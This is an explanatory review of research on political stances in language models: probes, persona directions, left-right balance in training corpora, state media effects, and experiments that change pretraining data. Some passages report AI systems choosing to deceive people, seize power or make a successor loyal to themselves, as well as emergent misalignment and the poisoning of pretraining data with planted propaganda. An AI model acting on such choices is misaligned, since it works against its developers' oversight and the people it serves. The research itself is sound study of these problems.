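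Training can change more than a prompt does. Sturgeon and colleagues used a scale on which false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each historical figure moved the figures' false beliefs up the scale by only 0.05, and the model defended 14% of them when challenged. A more intensive method, which also trains the model to describe itself as the character, moved them up by 0.12, and the model defended 62% of them.

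The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. Emergent misalignment increased falsehoods that deny or excuse historical atrocities by 0.28.

### An opinion, a prediction or a persona?

The signal Pradhan and colleagues found could be an opinion, a prediction of the model's own answer, or part of the assistant character the model plays.

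A probe at the start of a reply could detect that the model is about to praise or criticise the user's view, because models can prepare parts of an answer in advance. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes how a model's activations can represent a planned answer and influence the words leading up to it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that a user's stated opinion reaches the last token's activations before the layers where the model settles on its answer.

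The advocacy results count against the simplest version of this explanation. The reply supports the requested position whether or not it is the model's side, but the probe still distinguishes the two cases, so it must be detecting something other than which position the reply will support. It could still be detecting which side the model would pick if forced to choose, because the researchers trained it to predict that.

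Whether this disposition counts as an opinion depends on the standard. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for a belief-like state include uniformity, use and coherence. The signal is partly uniform, because the probes work across subjects although the directions differ. The evidence that models use it comes from steering two models, and ablation had no effect. Coherence is untested, because each framing had only one English template and every user who asked for help stated a leaning. The signal might not persist if the prompts were reworded or the conversation were longer.

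The persona explanation has the most support. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may partly track a general assistant persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction for this persona in three models by comparing activations from their default behaviour with those from role-play. Steering the models away from the assistant end of this direction made them more likely to take on other identities. If a model's activations shift toward the assistant end when it agrees with a prompt, a probe for agreement could be detecting this direction.

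Gilg and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained a probe to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B preferred when acting as its default assistant, then had the model play an evil character. The character's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), but the probe's readings correlated positively with the character's (0.24). The probe was therefore partly tracking the active character's preferences.

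In Qwen-3.5-122B, changing the persona's party reversed the probe's relative scores for Democratic and Republican statements. In Gemma, the probe separated the two kinds of statements strongly with the Democratic persona but hardly at all with the Republican one. Gilg and colleagues found no clear preference that persisted across personas.

Steering could make the evil character choose a harmless task, so the probe was detecting more than obedience to the persona prompt. But personas share preferences only to a limited extent. A probe trained on Qwen's default assistant didn't work at all on a version trained to be sadistic.

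Pradhan and colleagues ran every test with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", so the side they measured is best described as the default assistant's. Repeating the experiment with liberal and conservative personas would test whether that side changes with the persona. If the probe still detected the default assistant's side while the model argued and chose as a partisan, that would be evidence that the side belongs to the model and not just to the persona.

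## What views do training corpora contain, and do models match them?

An assistant learns its default side on a policy during training, which consists mostly of predicting text that people wrote. If more of that text favours one side, the model could learn to favour it too. The companies behind the best-known assistants don't publish their training data, so researchers study open models whose developers do.

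In the study that also supplied the issue-by-issue score for voting-advice statements, Ceron and colleagues measured how many training documents lean left or right, which side the documents take on eight policy issues, and whether the models take the same sides. The first version examined OLMo 2, and the current version examines its successor, OLMo 3, along with Falcon2 and Pythia.

### Counting left- and right-leaning documents

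The main pretraining mix for OLMo 3 contains 5.93 trillion tokens, too many to label, so Ceron and colleagues labelled random samples of documents drawn by reservoir sampling. To sample 200,000 documents, a program keeps the first 200,000 it reads. It then adds document number *i* with probability 200,000/*i*, replacing a random document already in the sample. This gives every document the same chance of ending up in the sample, even if the size of the corpus is unknown in advance. In the first version, samples of 100,000 and 200,000 documents from the same corpus contained almost the same share of left-leaning text (4.1% and 4.3%), so random sampling adds little error.

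Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document as left, right or neutral. If one label was left or right and the other was neutral, the document counted as taking that side. If the labels were on opposite sides, the researchers used Gemma's. "Neutral" covers both non-political text and political text with no evident leaning, so a recipe and a centrist essay get the same label. The researchers checked the labels against a baseline of 4,434 articles from 94 of the most visited US news outlets of 2019, which human annotators had placed on a seven-point scale from very left to very right.

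About 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, compared with 2.5% of the post-training documents. The pretraining corpora contained 1.66 to 2.55 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents, and the post-training sets contained 4.46 to 6.28 times as many.

The labelling errors could make these ratios too high or too low. The two models correctly labelled 75% of right-leaning news articles and 59% of left-leaning ones. If they did the same in the corpora, a measured left-to-right ratio of 2 would correspond to a true ratio of about 2.5 (2 × 0.75 / 0.59).

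Neutral documents mislabelled as political are a bigger worry, because there are so many of them to mislabel. Gemma alone put 9% of the neutral news articles on one side or the other. Most neutral documents in the corpora are much easier to recognise than neutral news. When Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 of them by topic, the largest groups included casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic, and only about 2% fell into a group on government and elections. But if the models mislabelled even 2% of the neutral documents, those errors would make up more than a third of the 5.4% of documents labelled political.

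The researchers also checked the result without a language model, by counting documents from news outlets with a known leaning. In RefinedWeb, the corpus behind Falcon2, 1.34% of documents came from left-leaning outlets and 0.22% from right-leaning ones, so left-leaning outlets supplied 86% of the documents from the two groups. About three-quarters of the 94 outlets lean left by the annotators' ratings. The first version weighted the counts to offset this, which lowered the left's share in RefinedWeb to 62%. Both figures show a left lean, but its size depends heavily on the baseline. The raw figure describes the text a model is trained on from these outlets, while the weighted one is closer to a test of whether the corpus favours left-leaning outlets beyond their share of the list.

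### Scoring a corpus on eight issues

A general leaning doesn't show where a corpus stands on a particular policy, so Ceron and colleagues also had a language model label whether each political document supported or opposed each of the eight policies. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the corpus's stance score is:

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

With 800 supporting and 200 opposing documents, the score is (800 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.6. The formula excludes documents that take no position on the policy. The table shows the scores calculated from the researchers' counts for RefinedWeb and the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia.

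| Policy | Side coded as left | RefinedWeb: support / oppose | RefinedWeb score | Pile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger welfare state | Support | 658 / 310 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy (cooperation, trade) | Support | 475 / 307 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| More environmental protection | Support | 839 / 217 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil and minority rights) | Support | 2,044 / 641 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
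| Law and order | Oppose | 705 / 919 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | Oppose | 397 / 1,153 | −0.49 | −0.47 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | Oppose | 287 / 689 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Oppose | 234 / 280 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

On each of the eight issues, most documents in both corpora that take a position take the left-coded side. Their share ranges from almost four in five on the environment to just over half on migration.

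The researchers tested two candidate labelling models, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-mini, on 200 documents that people had labelled. Precision (how often an assigned label is correct) averaged 0.77 for Qwen and 0.78 for GPT across the issues. It was lowest for law and order, at 0.69 for both models. Only 26 to 68 of the test documents took a side on each issue, so these figures are rough.

The choice of labelling model affects the size of the scores much more than their order. In the first version, Llama 3.1 70B labelled political documents from OLMo 2's main pretraining corpus, which scored about 0.78 on a larger welfare state and 0 on open foreign policy. With the current version's labels, the same corpus scores 0.53 and 0.23, but the ranking of the eight issues hardly changed. A correlation between corpus and model is therefore more dependable than any claim about how one-sided a corpus is.

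### What a correlation of 0.88 leaves open

Ceron and colleagues compared the corpus scores with the models' scores on the voting-advice statements. The correlation averaged 0.88 across the pairs of models and datasets. For Pythia and the Pile, it was 0.66, which was not statistically significant.

A high correlation doesn't mean that a model is as one-sided as its corpus. Suppose researchers score a corpus and a model on three invented issues:

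| Issue | Corpus: documents for / against | Corpus score | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-centre charge | 65 / 35 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Nuclear power | 45 / 55 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Rent control | 40 / 60 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Both sets of scores average zero, which simplifies the formula for the correlation:

r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²) = 0.42 / √(0.14 × 1.26) = 1

The correlation is perfect in this example, but the model's scores are three times as extreme as those of its corpus. On the charge, the corpus is split 65–35, while the model's score is the equivalent of 95–5. Researchers also need to report the gap between the scores, which averages 0.4 here, to find out whether models copy, soften or exaggerate the balance in their data. Even then, the scales would be hard to compare, because the corpus score is based on documents and the model's score is based on answers to short statements.

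With only eight issues, the correlations are also imprecise. The usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.46 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.88, and −0.08 to 0.93 for Pythia's 0.66. Averaging over several models doesn't narrow these intervals much, because every comparison uses the same eight issues. In the first version, five of the seven pairs also involved successive stages of a single model.

The coding of the issues raises the correlation further. Supporting the policy counts as left on four issues and right on the other four, so two sources that both lean left will have mostly positive scores in the first half of the table and mostly negative scores in the second. A hypothetical model that took the left side of every issue with equal strength, scoring 0.5 on the first four and −0.5 on the last four, would correlate at 0.91 with RefinedWeb and 0.90 with the Pile, even though its scores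 would not reflect which majorities in the corpus are large and which are small.

A shared left lean alone could therefore produce an average correlation as high as 0.88. The result supports the claim that models and corpora lean the same way overall, but not the stronger claim that a model's stance on each issue follows the balance of documents on that issue. To test the stronger claim, researchers could reverse the signs of the four right-coded issues, so that positive always means left, and recalculate the correlation. The imaginary model would then have the same score on every issue, so its lean alone could not produce a correlation.

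It is also difficult to tell which corpus a model learned its stances from, because the corpora are so alike. The four pretraining corpora in the current version correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. A model whose stances correlated at 0.88 with RefinedWeb would have to correlate at 0.84 or more with the Pile, even if it had never been trained on the Pile. The similarity between corpora could explain why models from different companies express similar stances, but the comparison can't rule out another shared cause, such as similar post-training.

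### The public or the training data?

More issues and a human comparison group would help with some of these problems. An earlier study, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025), has both. It used 32 questions from a survey about US Supreme Court cases. One question was whether states could ban large religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court sided with the churches, and 53.6% of respondents agreed, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

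The researchers asked eight models each question 30 times, using six prompts. They also searched five corpora for documents containing keywords from each case, such as "lethal injection" or the names of the parties. Llama 3 70B rated how strongly each document supported the Court's decision on a scale from 1 to 5. For Dolma, the corpus used to train the original OLMo, the number of documents behind each case's average rating ranged from 57 to 2,005.

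The views of two versions of OLMo correlated with those in Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. Neither version correlated significantly with the general public, Democrats or Republicans, and tests for comparing overlapping correlations confirmed that both were closer to the corpus than to any of these groups. If OLMo resembled Dolma only because both lean left, it should have resembled Democratic respondents too. This is therefore better evidence than the eight-issue comparison that a model and its corpus share something more specific than a general political leaning.

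The result didn't hold for every model. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a public stand-in for its unpublished training data, and at 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could be chance. BLOOMZ, which is multilingual, correlated with none of its corpora. GPT-4o and Gemma correlated significantly with Dolma, although nobody outside their companies knows what they were trained on. As in the comparison by Ceron and colleagues, a match with a corpus is weak evidence that the model learned from that corpus in particular.

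The document ratings may also reflect how rulings were reported rather than opinions about them. One of the cases, Jones v. Mississippi, made it easier to sentence minors to life without parole. Only 29.4% of the public and 22% of Democrats agreed with the ruling, but the documents in Dolma averaged 4.01 out of 5 in support of it. Llama may have given high support ratings to articles that merely reported the ruling. A model trained on many such reports might also choose the Court's answer because it appeared often in its training data. The model and the corpus would then match because both reflect how the press described the case.

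Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between OLMo's answers and its post-training data. But they found relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in one post-training dataset and 10 in the other, too few to conclude that this data had no effect.

### Social issues and economic issues in C4

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) suggests that the left lean in web text varies by subject. It examines 15 political topics in C4, about 750 gigabytes of filtered English web text, and finds strong progressive leanings on social and cultural topics such as gender equality and abortion rights, but relatively balanced text on economic ones. Google trained its T5 model on C4, and according to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, C4 also made up 12.5% of the training data for Google's LaMDA.

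This seems to conflict with the scores for RefinedWeb and the Pile, where opponents of free-market policies outnumber supporters by almost three to one. Part of the explanation may be that Ceron and colleagues, in the first version of their study, scored stances only in documents already labelled left- or right-leaning. An ordinary business article that assumes competition is beneficial would probably be labelled neutral and excluded, whereas a study that samples documents by topic could include it. The topics also differ, and the same writers can divide differently over "free markets" than over "tax increases".

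For the C4 study, language models labelled each document from several political perspectives, and the perspective can have a large effect on the label. *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes an editorial on tax reform. From the perspective of a left-wing opponent of tax increases, the editorial was rated nearly centrist (−0.2) and strongly against the increases (−0.8). From the perspective of a right-wing supporter of tax increases, it was rated right-leaning (0.6) and in favour of them (0.5). Averaging the perspectives makes the label depend less on any one of them, but the researchers still have to choose which perspectives to include and how to weight them.

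The summary compares C4's stances with those of two small models. The correlation was 0.56 for Llama 3.2 3B, which was significant, and 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B, which was not. With only 15 topics, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. Llama took the same side as C4 on 13 topics and Gemma on 12. This is weak evidence of a close match, because C4 was mostly supportive on 12 of the 15 topics, so a model that supported everything would have matched it as often as Gemma did.

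### Why equal numbers wouldn't make a corpus balanced

The numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents in a corpus leave out most of what determines a model's exposure to each side. Keeping equal numbers of both is therefore an easily defined but incomplete remedy for a lean in the data.

Models train on some documents more often than others. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model, explains how its developers first removed duplicates, which cut the number of web pages from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. They then divided the pages into 24 topics, one of them politics, and 20 levels of quality, and chose how much of each to use. Some sources were several times larger in the final mix than in the original pool. Repetition increased one collection of mathematical web pages from 34 billion tokens to 152 billion, while web pages overall shrank from 8.14 trillion tokens to 4.51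 trillion.

Repetition can make a balanced corpus lopsided. If a corpus has 100 articles for the city-centre charge and 100 against it, its stance score is 0. If the supporting articles come from a source that the developers repeat four times, the model trains on 400 supporting copies and 100 opposing ones, and the score of its training data is 0.6. Removing duplicates also has a political effect, because an opinion column that hundreds of sites reprinted then counts the same as one that nobody shared. A 10,000-word essay and a 100-word comment also each count as one document, although the essay provides a hundred times as much text to learn from.

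Quality filtering can also change the political balance of a corpus, even when nobody is considering politics. The OLMo 3 developers trained their quality filter to rate text resembling chatbot conversations and clear answers to questions above ordinary web text. Such a filter could favour one side if the two sides publish in different places. Ceron and colleagues found this pattern in OLMo 2's data, where right-leaning documents came more often from blogs and left-leaning ones more often from established news outlets. OLMo 2's main pretraining corpus had 2.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the more heavily filtered corpus used for a later stage had 3.1.

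Removing the filter would bring back spam and poor writing along with the missing opinions. Balancing only the number of documents might pair carefully edited reporting from one side with hurried blog posts from the other, and the model could then learn that one side's views usually come with better arguments.

Left-leaning and right-leaning texts also cover different topics. In OLMo 3's main corpus, gender equality and affordable housing were among the 20 most common topics only in left-leaning text, while market prices and Christian faith were among the top 20 only in right-leaning text. A corpus with equal amounts of left- and right-leaning text could therefore still contain mostly left-leaning text about gender and mostly right-leaning text about markets, and a model trained on it might lean the same way on each subject.

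Left- and right-leaning documents on the same topic may address different questions. In OLMo 2's data, left-leaning documents about climate change stressed urgency and scientific authority, while right-leaning ones stressed economic stability and national sovereignty. Documents can also differ in subject from the statements used to test a model. The foreign policy documents were mostly about matters such as Ukraine, the Middle East and US trade, whereas the voting-advice statements on foreign policy were mostly about the European Union. Equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents on foreign policy would therefore be little evidence that a model had been trained on both sides of the argument over the EU.

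Including equal numbers of documents on each side of an issue can conflict with the evidence, as equal treatment of opposing requests can. For example, half the documents might deny that congestion charges reduce traffic. But removing the documents that make this false claim could remove many of those that oppose the charge, along with any sound arguments they contain about fairness to people who have to drive. A developer could try to balance the value judgments while keeping the factual claims in line with the evidence, but most political documents contain both.

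Comparing existing corpora can't show which of these differences affect a model's stance, because corpora differ in several ways at once. A source with more left-leaning text may also have better editing, different topics and more repetition. To separate these effects, researchers have to change one property of the data while holding the others fixed, then train a model on the result.

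## Does changing the pretraining data change the stance?

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so they continued pretraining two finished models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on partisan text. RoBERTa is an older kind of model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text.

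The researchers compiled six collections of similar size, one each of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and from Reddit. The "centrist" Reddit posts came from forums that weren't about politics. The researchers removed posts that a classifier labelled hateful, to study the effect of ordinary partisan text.

The researchers measured each model's leaning relative to the midpoint of the Political Compass Test. For RoBERTa, they compared the probabilities it gave to words like "agree" and "disagree" for the gap in "I … with this statement". GPT-2 wrote replies, which a separate program labelled.

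The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. Left-leaning Reddit posts had a particularly large effect, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian). Most shifts were small. On average, Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.90, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.61.

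In Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction of the quiz's scoring, the average economic shifts are smaller than the typical effect of reversing one answer from one extreme to the other. The six-point social shift is equivalent to about 13 reversed answers out of 43, so it is much harder to dismiss as noise.

Training RoBERTa on larger collections of partisan text, or for more passes through them, didn't push it to the ends of either axis. Feng and colleagues suspect that a model's existing leaning is hard to change. Another possibility is that much partisan text doesn't mention the quiz's propositions, so adding more of it barely changes the answers.

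Feng and colleagues then trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech and false political claims, using the same labelled examples for each. Overall accuracy on hate speech hardly differed, but the scores for particular targets did:

| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
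| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |
| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and the right-leaning versions were better at detecting it against white people and men. The last row only partly supports this, because the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts had the lowest score for men. Versions trained on one side's text were also stricter about false claims from the other side's media. The pretraining text therefore affected judgments other than political opinions, although most of the differences were only a point or two.

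### From state media to chatbots' answers

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six linked studies, mostly about China, on whether government control of the media affects language models through their training data. The studies compare pairs of answers to the same question and record which is more favourable to a government, so they don't need a left–right scale or a definition of neutrality.

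The researchers started with two sets of text that they could trace to the Chinese state: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus built from web crawls, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles.

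About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies. The matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1, but the researchers identified the matches by copied text and the Wikipedia pages by web address. When they also searched for text copied from Wikipedia, the ratio was 12 to 1.

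The second study looked for traces of the same text in commercial models, whose training data is unpublished. The researchers picked 20-word phrases typical of the state articles, gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words and checked whether they produced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text no more often, even though the state phrases were harder to guess. The training data therefore probably included the articles or copies of them, but this doesn't show that the text influenced the models' stance.

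### The experiment with scripted news

To test for an influence, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese text. They made three versions, each with up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one kind:

- **Scripted news:** articles that the government had written.
- **Other state-controlled news:** articles without a known script, matched to the scripted ones by topic, date and length.
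- **General web text:** a random sample of Chinese documents from CulturaX that didn't match the state articles.

They then gave every version the same English-language post-training and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a model that had received only the post-training, and chose the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would choose each model's answer about half the time. It chose the answer from the model further trained on 6,400 scripted documents almost 80% of the time.

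The other two collections serve as controls. Any additional training in Chinese could have shifted the answers, since people who write in Chinese may describe China more favourably than people who write in English. The general web text measures that effect. Training on newspaper articles about Chinese politics could also have shifted them, and the matched articles measure that effect. All three collections made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect, so something specific to the scripted articles must account for part of its effect.

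The matched articles also came from state-controlled media, so the gap between them and the scripted news shows only the added effect of scripting. The full effect of state control is probably larger. Even the general web text may include state influence that the researchers couldn't detect.

A win rate shows how often the answers shifted, but not how far. The researchers' example, the question "Is China an autocracy?", shows that some answers reversed completely:

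| Text added to Llama 2 | Answer after 64,000 documents |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

The experiment differs from ordinary pretraining in ways that probably make the effect larger. The added text was all of one kind, whereas state articles made up less than 2% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. The text was also added at the end of pretraining, and recent text tends to influence models more. A model already trained on billions of words of Chinese might have changed less. Waight and colleagues describe the result as a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training. They also repeated the experiment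 with Llama 3.1.

None of the collections was selected for being critical of the Chinese government, so the experiment doesn't show whether critical text would move a model equally far in the other direction.

### Asking in two languages

The scripted news affected answers in other languages too, but mostly in those that share written characters, and therefore tokens, with simplified Chinese. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. If commercial models learned from state media in the same way, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

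In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in the two languages. One answer in each pair was translated so that both appeared in the same language and the assistants couldn't tell which was which. They chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time when the question was about China and 52.8% of the time when it wasn't. In a larger test with an LLM judge, the larger model in each family had the larger language gap. On questions about China, the judge chose the answer originally written in Chinese 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

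The fifth study found the same pattern with questions from real users of ChatGPT and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

These audits can't separate the effect of state media from that of other Chinese text, because any Chinese source could contribute to the gap. The Llama 2 experiment shows only that state text can have such an effect. Developers' choices also matter. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese company's model, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of the questions.

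The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language, so the country's own media probably supply much of the text in that language about its politics. The researchers asked models about each country's leaders and institutions in its own language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers in its language tended to favour the government compared with their answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages differed little, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

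The pattern might instead arise because English-language writers are especially critical of governments that restrict the press. This is less likely because the pattern also appeared when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for the comparison. They also asked about the United States and China in each language, to check that the models weren't just more positive in some languages. But the result is a correlation across countries, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including which citizens write online and what they are afraid to write. Censorship could produce the same pattern by removing criticism, even if the government published nothing itself.

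The models in these audits are now old, but Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the memory test, the bilingual audit and the 37-country comparison with the newest models available when the article appeared. Their companion website presents the results, so the language gap persisted in models from 2026. But only the experiment on open Llama models changed the training data.

State media can influence models in this way even if no government is trying to. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text planted on the web to influence models can also reach pretraining corpora.

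Some developers remove suspected propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Latvian company blocked websites linked to Russian propaganda. The company then sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 topic groups and deleted groups with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. It probably also removed writing by critics of the Russian government, because they discuss the same subjects. The five benchmarks for the resulting base model cover grammar, reading, reasoning and knowledge, so they don't show whether the filtering changed the model's stances.

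### Training from scratch on different text about AI

Continued pretraining can't show what effect the same text would have if it were included throughout training. To study this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch in *Alignment Pretraining*, although with text about AI instead of politics. They tested whether training a model on text about AI systems deceiving people or seizing power makes it more likely to choose such actions itself.

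Researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most text about AI and filled the gap by repeating other documents. For the remaining two, they added artificial documents, such as news stories and textbook chapters, to ordinary web text, at about 1% of the data. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

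The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two actions to choose from. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The artificial documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect generalises. The table shows how often the base models chose the harmful action.

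| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Changing about 1% of the training text moved the answers by as much as 36 percentage points, and the improvement carried over to situations the documents hadn't described. One set of documents lowered the rate of harmful choices by 36 points in one model, while an almost equal number raised it by only 6 points in the other.

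The documents' content may explain part of this. In many of the favourable stories, an AI considers the harmful option and rejects it, so the stories give reasons against that option as well as an example to follow. The unfavourable stories may also have added little, because the model had already been trained on science fiction and articles about the dangers of AI. Either way, the number of documents on each side would have been a poor predictor of the model's answers.

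The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on favourable stories still chose the harmful action less often than the model trained on ordinary web text (9% of the time, compared with 34%). The harm from the unfavourable stories disappeared, and the model trained on them also chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

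The timing of the text also mattered. A model trained on the favourable stories only in the last 1% of base training, with about a tenth as many tokens, ended up after post-training within about two percentage points of the model trained on them throughout. This supports the suspicion that Waight and colleagues' experiment overestimates the effect the same text would have if spread through pretraining, because it put all its scripted news at the end.

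Tice and colleagues trained only one model per mixture, because each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time. Chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain a 36-point gap, but they could explain a 6-point one.

The results may not transfer directly to political stances. The stories describe how an AI behaves, and the test identifies the model as an AI, so the model only has to act like the characters in the stories. An opinion piece on the city-centre charge shows what one person thinks. To express the same view by default, a model would also have to treat that view as one its assistant character would hold.

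### Does the answer follow the proportion?

If stance simply followed the balance of the data, gradually changing the mixture should gradually change the answers. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured social stereotyping in 25 models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining data. Five of them used different proportions of two corpora, DCLM and Dolma. The score is the percentage of cases in which a model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its counterpart, so 50% means no overall preference.

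| Share of DCLM in the mixture | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype score | 60.97% | 61.82% | 61.40% | 63.49% | 61.92% |

The scores don't rise or fall steadily from one end to the other, and the highest comes from a mixture. But much of the variation could be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten copies of a smaller model trained on identical data with different random starting points, and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 percentage points. The copies differed much more on some types of stereotype, by up to 19 points for physical appearance on another test.

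Removing Reddit also had inconsistent effects. Gender scores moved closer to 50% on both of the researchers' tests, but race scores moved in opposite directions. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to tackle bias during pretraining, but there is little in these results to show how. The experiment is also a weak test of balancing the data, because the mixtures combined whole corpora without controlling the share of stereotyped text.

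A text's style can also affect how much a model learns from it. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models on conflicting factual claims and found that the models favoured claims from formal texts with few spelling errors. The models seemed to rely more on texts that resembled most of their training data, and the researchers could create or erase such preferences by changing which features were associated with the majority. If the same is true of opinions, that is another reason equal numbers of documents wouldn't give both sides equal influence.

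### Did the encoding change, or only the answers?

Feng and colleagues, Waight and colleagues, and Tice and colleagues all measured only their models' answers, so their results don't show whether the new text changed how a model represents both sides of an issue or only which side it expresses.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of the encoding is a study of toxic language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. They trained two models at each share of 4chan text from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points.

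They then trained a linear probe on each attention head to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. The probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the model with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). More heads also reached the highest accuracies. The models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan posts rose, but steering also became better at reducing the toxicity, up to a point.

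Li, Chen and colleagues explain this with the idea that a model has more properties to represent than dimensions to represent them in, so some directions have to overlap. They define a property's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other property:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Each *v* is a direction scaled to length one. If two directions have an overlap of 0.8, pushing an activation one unit along the first also moves it 0.8 units along the second. In a toy model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, the patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped most with others, and the overlap dropped sharply when the researchers added more examples.

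Something similar could happen with stance. If a corpus contained very few opponents of the city-centre charge, and most of them were angry, a model might represent opposition to the charge along nearly the same direction as anger. More varied opposing texts could separate the two. Nobody has shown this for political positions. Even the toxicity result needs another control, because the model with 4chan text trained on about 28% more text in total, and some of the gain may have come from the extra training.

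The result also concerns recognition rather than preference. For stance, changing the data could affect how clearly a model distinguishes the two sides, which side it defaults to when none is named, or both.

Studies of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, show when such directions appear. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous traits in OLMo 3. Usable directions emerged within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although humour had barely emerged by the end. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished assistant. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotypes also emerged early in a small OLMo 2 model, rising most steeply in the first 7% or so of pretraining.

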